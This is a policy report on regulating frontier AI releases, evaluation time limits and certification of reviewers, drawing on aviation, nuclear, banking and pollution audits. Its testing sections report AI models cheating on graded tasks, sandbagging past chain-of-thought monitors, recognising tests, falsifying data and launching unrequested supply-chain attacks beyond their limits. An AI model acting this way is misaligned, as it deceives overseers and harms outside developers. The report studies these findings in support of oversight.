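Salvador counts use inside the company as a kind of deployment. The regulator could set different requirements for internal use. For example, it could give less attention to biased answers if only trusted employees have access. But the company would still need a card before its own engineers could use the model.

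Salvador considers secret internal use one of the hardest problems to solve. A company could finish a supervised training run, copy the model and start using it the same day without customers noticing. It could also show the regulator one model and use another. Researchers have trained models to imitate weaker ones until somebody enters a password, so a cheating developer could pass the tests with the same model it planned to release. Volkswagen did something similar in 11 million cars, using software that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests. The deception ended after an employee defied his superiors and told the regulators. Salvador therefore wants protection and rewards for employees of AI companies who report violations.

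The case for a gate before internal deployment has grown stronger since 2024, because companies now use their models for real work on their own systems. But the attack on Hugging Face in July and OpenAI's containment failure in September happened earlier, during testing and training, so this gate would have come too late for either. The training authorisation would have to cover the danger at those stages, with conditions on network access and on how quickly staff can stop a run.

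Employees who work with a model all day find faults that tests miss, so making them wait for the full set of release tests would deprive reviewers of useful evidence. A lighter review before internal use makes more sense. The reviewer would ask which systems the model can reach, who monitors it and whether they can shut it down. Questions about what outsiders might do with the model can wait until the company plans to release it. OpenAI has split its own reviews in roughly this way since November, though it still approves its own models.

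### Who could block a release?

Later proposals are less demanding than Salvador's. None described below would require permission to train a model, and they differ a good deal on who could stop its release.

In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal legislation, which Khan (2026) describes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology. Under the blueprint, once CAISI, the federal testing office, had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block the release. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

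This would still be an improvement on voluntary testing, because a company that ignored a serious warning would have to do so in public. But as Khan notes, the requirement is weakest when CAISI is busiest, and a report cannot undo a catastrophe. She suggests a limited extension, instead of automatic permission, when CAISI misses a deadline. That seems the better default, provided the extension ends. Otherwise, an underfunded office could delay a harmless model for months.

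Anthropic goes further and wants governments to be able to "block or deter" dangerous releases. It presents this power as a set of options. A government agency would review the developer's reports and those of an independent evaluator, and it could act on any of four violations:

- the developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluation;
- the evaluator was not qualified or had a conflict of interest;
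- the evaluator did not get enough time or access;
- the developer's or the evaluator's own assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. Anthropic also lists possible limits on the agency, such as requiring it to go to court.

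Khan compares Anthropic's approach to the FAA's. Both include the power to stop a product, but Anthropic's framework does not make a developer wait for a certificate. The system card is due when the model comes out, and the independent evaluator regularly reviews the company's latest risk report, which may be months old. A dangerous model could therefore reach the public before the agency had grounds to act.

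One of the optional limits would also bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. If the developer and the evaluator both wrongly concluded that a model was safe, officials who disagreed could act only if they found a fault in the reports or the evaluation. This limit would protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but it would make the choice of evaluator very important.

In 2023, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal called for licences that depended on testing before release. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would instead require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing a covered model, but would let them release it even if the results were bad. Developers that released a covered model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

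| Proposal | Where the developer must stop | Who can block a release |
|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* | Before training and before release | The regulator, if the evidence does not convince it |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Before release, to join the testing programme | The law bars release by developers that refuse to take part |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Before public release, until the evaluation ends or the deadline passes | Nobody |
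| Anthropic's framework | Nowhere, though it must publish its reports | An agency or a court, after a violation |

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, matters more for funding. Khan reads it as implying about $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its present budget. The draft would also require developers to report incidents. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described the blocking power the company wanted as going beyond anything then before Congress. That was no longer true after the Senate draft on blocking unsafe models appeared in September.

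A November 2026 paper, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, includes hazard levels and resident examiners. Both ideas have precedents. Biological laboratories follow stricter rules for more dangerous organisms. American bank supervisors station examiners permanently at the largest banks, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at every nuclear plant.

Such arrangements could solve much of the problem of pace. A developer could release an update that left a model at the same hazard level after notifying the regulator, while an update that moved it up a level would go to a board for review. An examiner who already knew the company's systems could check the developer's classification in days, whereas a new board would first have to learn how those systems worked. But people who spend years inside a company can come to see things its way. For this reason, the NRC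 limits how long an inspector may stay at one plant, and an AI regulator would need a similar rule.

### Cost and delay

Salvador grades twelve practical problems with his design and rates five, including delay, as needing much more work. The regulator will demand more evidence than the company would have collected for itself, and collecting it takes time. He worries that the United States could lose its lead over China as a result.

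He replies that the stages overlap. The two sides plan the tests while the model is training, and officials start checking results before testing ends. Testing a model is also quicker than flying an aircraft for thousands of hours. He also expects reviews to get faster with practice, and points out that the FDA's median time to approve a new drug fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022.

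The comparison with the FDA is only partly reassuring. Company fees paid for many of the extra reviewers, and 11 months would be far too long for a model that a rival might overtake in seven weeks. The overlap is a better argument, but it does not shorten the wait before training, when expensive computers may sit idle. A regulator could shorten that wait by authorising a year's training in advance, up to a stated level of ability, and requiring a new application only if forecasts or results exceeded that level.

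### Small firms

Approval tends to favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and already know the regulator. Salvador considers this a minor problem for frontier AI because only rich companies can afford to train such models. He suggests using fees from large developers to subsidise smaller ones.

This is hard to reconcile with his account of the threshold. He cites research finding that the computation needed for a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP in August 2024 would need a tenth as much by November 2026 and would escape review. Computing also gets cheaper. Training a model at the threshold cost more than $150 million in 2024, and he cites a projection that matching its abilities will cost about $1 million by 2028. The regulator could lower the threshold to keep up, but then it would have to review many small firms.

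Anthropic sets a lower threshold, 10^25 FLOP, but covers only companies with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly spending on AI research and development. This protects small firms almost completely, but it also exempts a small firm that builds a dangerous model cheaply. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on a model's abilities may become necessary. Khan notes that OpenAI's blueprint would spare startups but doesn't specify the threshold or who would pay for compliance. One answer would be a free preliminary test, after which a small firm whose model scored low on dangerous abilities would have nothing more to do. The expensive stages would apply only to the few models that scored high.

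### Rules written too early

Nobody yet knows what to put in the certification basis, which Salvador calls perhaps the greatest threat to the idea. Like Carpenter and Ezell, he worries about harms that nobody has foreseen. Several small failures can also combine into a large one, even if the model meets every requirement. A certificate could then give the public false confidence.

Khan raises the same problem with OpenAI's blueprint, which relies on measurements of loss of control and of AI's ability to improve itself that do not exist yet. She is especially worried that Congress could replace state laws on the same risks with federal law, as OpenAI wants, before the federal tests are ready, which would leave a period with neither. Definitions alone can take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and four years later officials had still not settled what counts as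 a reportable incident.

These are good reasons to start with fewer approval stages. Salvador himself allows for a first version that only reviews models before release, with approval for training added later. He also suggests starting with broad principles and making the rules more specific as officials gain experience. Anthropic likewise accepts that governments could start with a lighter approach and revisit it as models advance.

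Rules would be easier to write for the gate before training than for the gate before release. Security and network isolation are familiar subjects, and a regulator can inspect both without knowing how to measure a model's intentions. It could require them now, together with forecasts at checkpoints, while still learning what evidence to require before release.

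## Can a review lasting a few weeks find the dangers that matter?

A few weeks is long enough to find many of a model's dangerous abilities, and a few days can be enough to find hacking abilities. But a few weeks is much too short to show that a dangerous behaviour is very rare, or to learn whether a model would help an untrained person in a real laboratory. Testers need only one successful attack to prove that a model can attack, but if they fail for a week, they may just not have tried the right thing.

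### What outside testers have had

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Apollo Research had three days to test it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). On two of those days, Apollo could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that limited time had reduced the depth of its work on whether monitors could catch Astra misbehaving. The institute could not complete the tests in which Astra would have acted as an agent.

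The version of the model that reviewers test matters too. As in CAISI's tests, developers may give reviewers a version with weaker safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse dangerous requests. They can also switch off the classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers.

| Tester and model | Published length of test | Version | Safeguards |
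|---|---|---|---|
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Final | A version without them was also available |
| Apollo Research, GPT-6 Astra | Three days | Near-final | No details published |
| SecureBio, GPT-6 Astra | None | Pre-release and helpful-only | Classifiers off when measuring ability |
| UK AISI, GPT-6 Astra | "Limited" | Pre-release | Cyber classifiers off in the test of supply-chain attacks |

The missing review lengths make the results harder to interpret, because finding no danger in a month is much stronger evidence of safety than finding none in an afternoon. Publishing the number of days would not help an attacker or a competitor.

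### What shows up in days

Testers can run automated tests in parallel, so Apollo ran a single scenario on Astra 30,000 times in its three days. Tests can also reveal hacking ability quickly. OpenAI's own experts gave Astra a browser's source code, standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents, but no hints. Astra took 29 hours to break into a build of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, it took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

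Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, got a less alarming result. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of the 226 challenges that are hardest to fake, which use real software and hardware. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and it reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that most medium and hard challenges remained unsolved.

OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, a level that depends on beating hardened targets. A reviewer who had only Irregular's results might well have rated it lower. Neither tester necessarily made a mistake, because a test result is only a minimum for what a model can do with the tools, time and computation it gets. A reviewer with a deadline should therefore run the standard tests and also devote substantial resources to a few serious attempts to get the model to produce the worst outcome.

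### A biology trial that took eight weeks

A model's hacking ability is unusually easy to test because the model can do the whole job on a computer. But testing whether it helps a novice make a biological virus requires putting novices in a laboratory.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over 39 four-hour sessions between June 26 and August 22, 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in.

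Four of the people with models (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of those without (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. People with models did somewhat better at growing cells and got further through most of the steps. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the range of uncertainty still included no benefit.

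A 30-day window like the one in the June 2026 executive order would have closed about halfway through the sessions. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, almost six months after the last session, so even a reviewer willing to wait would have received results on models that their developers had already superseded.

Reviewers use quicker substitutes, mainly written questions about laboratory problems. On one set of virology questions, Astra scored 55.8 percent in OpenAI's test, while human experts averaged 22.1 percent. Models already beat experts on such questions when Hong and colleagues ran their trial, but they gave novices little measurable help. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource. High scores therefore justify caution but don't prove danger. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology on that basis, and accepts that laboratory studies might change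 its assessment.

The trial doesn't show that Astra is harmless either, since Astra is much stronger than any model the participants used. It would make sense to run laboratory trials continuously, outside any single review, to work out which quick tests predict real help. The reviewer could then rely on those tests when a new model arrives.

### The supply-chain attacks

The best recent argument for outside testing comes from UK AISI. Models had recently attempted supply-chain attacks on real projects, meaning they tried to tamper with software that other people build into their own products. UK AISI designed a test to see whether Astra would do the same.

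UK AISI gave Astra a difficult hacking challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Everything was simulated, with other language models generating the responses to Astra's commands. In 60 of 499 runs (12 percent), Astra attacked targets outside the challenge, though nobody had asked it to. It wrote malicious code for an outside project, invented identities to deceive the developers, and made honest contributions to win their trust. When UK AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 in 500.

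Those figures appeared with the model on September 3. UK AISI published a fuller account on September 28, after OpenAI had started releasing the model. With OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The two reports may use different versions of the test or count different things, so the higher figure in the later report doesn't mean Astra had got worse.

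OpenAI's own test of a similar fault had given the opposite result. The company planted a tempting but forbidden target beside some very hard hacking problems. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked the target in 55.4 percent of runs, and Astra never did. On UK AISI's test, Astra strayed beyond its limits more than four times as often as Sol. A developer that relied on its own test would have badly overestimated how general the improvement was.

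Testing of this kind can itself go wrong. In an earlier exercise, UK AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks, in 122 runs altogether. It gave the agents access to the real internet so that they could download tools. OpenAI later described how GPT-5.6 Sol took two unauthorised actions outside the simulated network while looking for a way into it. UK AISI identified a possible cause: it hadn't told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet. An official reviewer would need containment at least as good as the developer's.

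### Three answers from one test

METR's usual test estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. In 2025 METR got a usable estimate of 162 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

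GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR's estimate depended on how it counted the runs in which it caught the model cheating. In one task, the model hid code in its early submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's normal rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
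| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR considered none of the three reliable. Running the same test for another month would hardly have helped, because the tasks were too short and too easy to cheat on. In July 2026, UK AISI also reported finding cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability.

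METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the general trend in AI progress. That is a reasonable expert judgement, but it would be a weak basis for approving a release because part of the evidence came from the applicant. METR itself warned readers not to treat its work as formal oversight.

### When the model knows it is a test

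A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises that it is being tested. It may then behave better than it would in ordinary use, or worse if it concludes that the setting is fake and nobody can get hurt.

Apollo found mentions of being tested in 41.1 percent of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6 percent. Astra rarely misbehaved in Apollo's scenarios, but Apollo said the low rates of misbehavior "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's real tendencies, because of Astra's awareness of being tested and the short testing period.

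The same doubt applies to the supply-chain result. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. The finding is much less worrying if Astra attacks only when it correctly believes nothing is real. But in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly decided that a real system was simulated and then went beyond their limits. A model that attacks whenever it thinks it is in a test is therefore dangerous if it is bad at telling tests from real systems.

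Reading the chain of thought catches only the awareness that a model writes down. UK AISI estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide the fact, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberately wrong answers. Nobody has shown that Astra does this without being told to, but OpenAI concedes that it probably couldn't reliably catch the model if it did.

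Testers can make a test harder to recognise by building it from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to earlier models and asked Astra to write the next turn of each conversation. Monitors flagged 34 of Astra's turns for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra still voiced suspicion that it was being tested in 9.6 percent of cases, but excluding the cases where either model did so barely changed the comparison. This is better evidence than an invented scenario would give. An outside reviewer could produce it only with access to the developer's records, which none of the short tests in the first table appears to have included.

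METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's faults were so obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse ones. METR would worry more about a future model with few visible faults, because it might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks ordinary pre-release testing cannot distinguish a model that has few faults from one that hides them.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a model fails at random in a fraction p of its runs. The chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5 percent and solve for p:

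p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model goes through n independent tests without a failure, its failure rate is below 3/n with 95 percent confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The same calculation in reverse gives the number of patients needed to detect a rare drug side effect.

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate is below | Failures still possible in a million uses |
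|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 20,000 | about 1 in 6,700 | 150 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

The true failure rate may be zero in every row, but the test can't show that. People use a popular model a million times in well under a day, so even after 3,000 clean runs, it could fail 1,000 times in that period. That may be tolerable if the failure is a rude answer, but not if it is an attack on somebody's network.

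Small tests also miss things that larger ones find. With the stricter instructions, UK AISI saw attacks in 2 of 500 runs. At that rate, a tester with time for only 100 runs would have had about a two-in-three chance of seeing none.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but they usually aren't. Say a tester writes 30 scenarios and runs each one 100 times. If every run of a scenario tends to end the same way, the tester has effectively tested only 30 cases, and the bound is 3/30, or 10 percent. Even a correlation of 0.1 between runs of the same scenario makes the 3,000 runs worth about 275 independent runs, which raises the bound from 0.1 percent to 1.1 percent.

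Apollo's results show how much the scenario matters. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the instructions explained the harm that false data would do, it falsified none in 20,000. At the first rate, Apollo would have expected about 34 cases in those 20,000 runs, so the change in wording almost certainly caused the drop. A tester who had used only the second set of instructions would not have discovered that Astra sometimes falsifies data.

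Reviewers with a few weeks would therefore do better to write many different scenarios, preferably ones the developer has never seen, than to run a few scenarios thousands of times.

### Stating how much a review supports

Readers need to know how thorough a review was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express this.

| Level | Time | Access | What it can still miss |
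|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, plus some internal information | Abilities that are hard to draw out, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Internal records, past incidents and interviews with staff | Problems in areas not sampled, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, systems and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
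| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, with checks on the hardware and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1 the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. The auditor would typically conclude that "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks", and state how long the test lasted and what kind of access it had. At AAL-2 the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the model on sale is the one it examined.

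Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. These are small sums for a company training such models. As of January 2026, they did not consider the top two levels feasible.

A 30-day review could reach AAL-1 at best, and Apollo's three days with Astra were shorter than even a usual AAL-1 audit. The scale's main weakness is that it combines time, access and independence in one number. Apollo's newer four-month assignment inside OpenAI is as long as an AAL-2 audit but narrower in scope, so a single label could easily overstate how thorough it is. A reviewer should report time, access and independence separately, along with the overall level.

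The levels describe the review, but officials also need a way to describe how serious its findings are. Testers will probably find some jailbreak, a technique for getting a model past its safeguards, in any model they examine for long enough, so officials must decide whether it is bad enough to delay a release. OpenAI reported that four private firms had found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's severity criteria, but another developer might use different criteria.

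The Frontier Model Forum has drafted a common scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking, as Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports. It gives each jailbreak a score from 0 to 3 on four questions:

- how much it adds to what an attacker could already do with other tools;
- how many unrelated kinds of attack it works for;
- how little skill and effort it takes to use;
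- how easy it is to find.

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical, and the gain in ability limits how high or low the rating can go. A jailbreak that only produces an attack criminals already sell matters little, even if anyone can find it in a minute. A jailbreak that restores nearly everything the model could do without safeguards gets the top score for gain.

The Forum is taking comments until December 21, 2026, and advises against relying on the draft before then. Its most debatable feature is the moving baseline. As other models and tools become more dangerous, the same jailbreak adds less and its score falls, even though it does as much damage as before. This is fair to a developer, because holding back one model achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But one careless company could lower everyone's ratings by releasing a dangerous model. Reviewers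 using the scale should therefore record which models and tools they took as the baseline.

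## How do other fields certify that a reviewer is competent?

Capable teams can get very different results, as OpenAI and Irregular did on GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability, so anyone relying on a review needs evidence that the reviewers were competent. Other fields examine individual reviewers, assess the organisations they work for, or do both.

### Certifying people and accrediting organisations

Personal certification formally recognises that an individual has shown the competence a role requires. Accreditation formally recognises that an organisation is competent to carry out a given kind of assessment. Having one doesn't guarantee the other. A chemical test can give unreliable results because the chemist misreads the instrument or because the laboratory has maintained it badly.

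ISO and IEC, two international organisations that write technical standards, publish a set of standards for assessors.

| Standard | Organisation it applies to | What the organisation does |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17024 | Certification body for persons | Examines individuals and certifies them for a role |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection body | Examines a product, plant or process and judges whether it meets requirements |
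| ISO/IEC 17025 | Laboratory | Runs tests or calibrates instruments |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certification body for products | Certifies that a product, process or service meets a standard |

Under ISO/IEC 17024, a certification body must analyse the job to identify the knowledge and skills it requires, and design an examination that measures them. Certificates expire, and to renew them, holders must show that they are still competent. The standard treats training and certifying the same people as a threat to impartiality, since a body that sells courses has a reason to pass its own students.

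Under the other three standards, the organisation itself defines what its staff must be able to do and checks that they can do it. Accreditation also has a stated scope, so a laboratory accredited to measure lead in water cannot claim accreditation for pesticides.

The inspection standard's 2012 edition also sorts inspection bodies by independence. A type A body must have no links to companies that design, make or sell what it inspects, while a type B body is part of a larger organisation and inspects only for that organisation. Boeing's unit of FAA designees looks much more like type B.

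National accreditation bodies, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, assess all these organisations. The accreditation bodies have their own standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and teams from their counterparts in other countries check whether they meet it, normally every four years. EU law allows only one accreditation body per country and forbids it to make a profit, while several compete in the United States. Competition could tempt an accreditation body to be lenient with its customers. Peer evaluation should limit this, but the evaluators may be lenient too, because their own organisations will also be evaluated.

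### Tests with known answers

Accreditors mostly look at procedures and records, while proficiency testing checks a laboratory's results. An organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories, which measure it and report their results without knowing the right answer. The organiser knows the answer from preparing the sample or from the results of expert laboratories.

The usual score is

z = (x − X) / σ

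where x is the laboratory's result, X the accepted value and σ the spread that the organiser considers acceptable. A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, one beyond 3 in either direction is a failure, and anything in between is a warning. Suppose a water sample contains 10 micrograms of lead per litre and σ is 0.8. A laboratory that reports 11.2 scores 1.5 and passes, while one that reports 12.8 scores 3.5 and fails.

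A single warning is weak evidence that a laboratory is incompetent. If a competent laboratory's errors are normally distributed with the spread assumed in the scoring, about 5 percent of its scores will fall outside the satisfactory range by chance. A laboratory that measures 40 substances should expect about two such scores per round, so the organiser should look for repeated failures. American medical laboratories typically receive five samples three times a year for each regulated test, and must get at least 80 percent right for most tests.

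Proficiency tests, like AI evaluations that the model recognises as tests, may not show normal performance. Staff who know which sample is the test can give it to their best analyst and measure it three times. American rules therefore require medical laboratories to handle test samples like patients' samples and forbid sending them to another laboratory for checking. The Houston Forensic Science Center goes further and slips invented cases into its analysts' ordinary work.

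### Bank examiners

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, trains and certifies its own examiners. New recruits spend their first 6 to 12 months alongside a training team in midsize and community banks, according to recruitment slides from the OCC (2022). They take part in real examinations, meet bank managers and suggest recommendations, with someone more experienced in charge.

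Recruits also take courses and follow a training plan they draw up with their managers. All this prepares them for the Uniform Commission Examination, the OCC's internal certification exam. An OCC careers page from 2013 describes several years of formal training before the exam. Those who pass are commissioned as National Bank Examiners, which qualifies them to examine national banks, and can go on to lead an entire examination. In 2004 the OCC also had separate commissions for specialists in asset management, bank information systems and consumer compliance.

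The long apprenticeship is the best part of this system, because the OCC sees how candidates handle real banks before it lets them run an examination. But the agency trains the candidates, sets the exam and employs those who pass. It has no course fees to lose by failing people, though if it were short of examiners it could make the exam easier, and outsiders would struggle to notice.

Qualified examiners can also find problems without getting them fixed. The Federal Reserve, which commissions its own examiners, supervised Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023. In a review the next month, the Fed counted 31 open supervisory findings at the bank, about three times the number at comparable banks. It concluded that supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was as it grew, and had let it take too long to fix the faults they did find.

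### Nuclear inspectors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets out its inspector training in Inspection Manual Chapter 1245. The NRC's *General Overview of the Inspector Training and Qualification Program* (2023) lists four kinds of competence: legal and regulatory knowledge, technical expertise, regulatory practice, and personal and interpersonal effectiveness. The last matters because inspectors have to get information from people who would rather not give it.

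Inspectors start the basic programme on their first day. Completing it lets them do limited inspection work under supervision while they study for a speciality. The NRC's *Reactor Operations Inspector Technical Proficiency Training and Qualification Journal* (2023), for example, covers federal regulations, the operating limits in a plant's licence, and how to decide whether safety equipment can still do its job. Trainees also work through four scenarios on judging how serious a finding is, and complete set activities on the job. Full qualification usually takes about two years.

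The traditional last step is an oral board, where experienced staff ask the candidate about situations that might arise at a plant. The questioning can show whether someone understands why a rule exists, which a multiple-choice test rarely does, though a confident speaker may do better than a careful one. Resident inspectors, who work permanently at a plant, now have a practical assessment board. The NRC's *Resident Inspector Technical Proficiency Training and Qualification Journal and Instructions for Completion* (2025) also provides for reassessment boards, mentors and a separate assessment of readiness for the site.

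The NRC's *Qualification Program for Reactor Inspectors* (2025) requires inspectors to take refresher training to keep their qualification. But when the NRC adds a new training requirement, it normally exempts inspectors who have already qualified and only encourages them to consider the extra courses. That is tolerable for reactors, which change slowly, but a reviewer who qualified on the AI models of 2024 would have learned little about supervising a model that attacks other people's software.

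The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio suggests that qualified reviewers may not be enough to protect the public. In March 2002, workers there discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) task force recommended training inspectors in this kind of corrosion, so a lack of knowledge was part of the problem. But the NRC's inspector general found that the agency had let the plant run until February 2002, instead of requiring an inspection by the end of 2001, largely to spare its owner the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC's chairman disputed this. If the inspector general was right, better-trained inspectors would not have changed the decision.

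### Europe's notified bodies

To sell a medical device in the EU, a manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, usually a private organisation that the manufacturer chooses and pays. Most devices in the lowest risk class are exempt. The EU has no equivalent of the FDA for medical devices. National authorities designate the notified bodies, and a 2017 regulation made designation much harder to obtain.

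A notified body must apply for specific technical codes, which determine what it can certify. For example, one code covers soft-tissue implants and another covers bone and joint implants. Under the regulation, a product reviewer also normally needs a relevant degree and four years' experience with healthcare products, including two with the kind of device or technology under review. The notified body has to document which of its staff may do which work.

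The national authority assesses the application with a team of experts, normally one from the European Commission and two from other member states. They read the files, visit the organisation and list what it must correct. The national authority makes the final decision after hearing the other countries' views. These joint assessments make it harder for a lenient country to attract business by approving weak organisations, whose certificates are valid throughout the EU. The authority monitors each notified body every year and fully reassesses it every five years.

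The old system had been too lax. In 2012 reporters from the BMJ, a medical journal, and the Daily Telegraph invented a hip implant whose paperwork resembled that of a model already withdrawn for safety reasons. They found a notified body prepared to approve it. This was in effect a blind proficiency test, which the authorities could have run themselves.

The stricter rules left too few reviewers. Europe had around 80 notified bodies for medical devices in the early 2010s, but only 20 had been designated under the new regulation when it took effect in May 2021. By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates. More than 17,000 certificates issued under the old rules were due to expire in the first five months of 2024.

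The EU responded in 2023 by extending the deadlines to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others, as long as manufacturers met certain conditions. Devices that had passed the weaker reviews could stay on sale for years longer because there weren't enough people to carry out the stronger ones. The new standards caused only part of the delay, since Brexit had also removed the British notified bodies and many manufacturers applied late or with incomplete files. By 2025 there were about 50 designated bodies.

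The EU's code for AI models has an exception for developers who cannot find a qualified evaluator. A strict standard for AI evaluators could cause a similar shortage there, and more developers could then use the exception.

### The same auditors under different rules

The best evidence on whether credentials produce honest reviews comes from Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire a certified auditor to measure their pollution three times a year. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator.

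The auditors were well qualified on paper. Each team had four members with degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and had to be recertified every two years. An audit firm could not work for the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose its certification for a false report. But the factory chose the auditor and typically paid about 24,000 rupees for work that cost roughly 40,000 to do properly, which suggests that some auditors never took the measurements.

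The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a different system:

- They chose the auditor at random, and the factory could not replace it.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

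Under the ordinary system, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. For soot and dust from boilers, they reported 73 percent of readings as just below the limit, but only 19 percent of repeat measurements fell in that range. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at the factories in the new one, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the result. The auditors already knew how to take a reading, and most would probably have passed a proficiency test.

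Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations at the factories in the new system. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit barely rose. The average reduction depends partly on a few factories with extreme readings, and shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues cap those readings.

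Because the researchers introduced the changes together, we cannot tell from the experiment which mattered most. Reports became noticeably more accurate when the bonus for accuracy began, but that comparison was not randomised. The changes probably depend on one another. Assigning auditors at random does little if the fee doesn't cover the work, and even well-paid auditors may skip the work if nobody checks.

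### The breast implants that passed inspection

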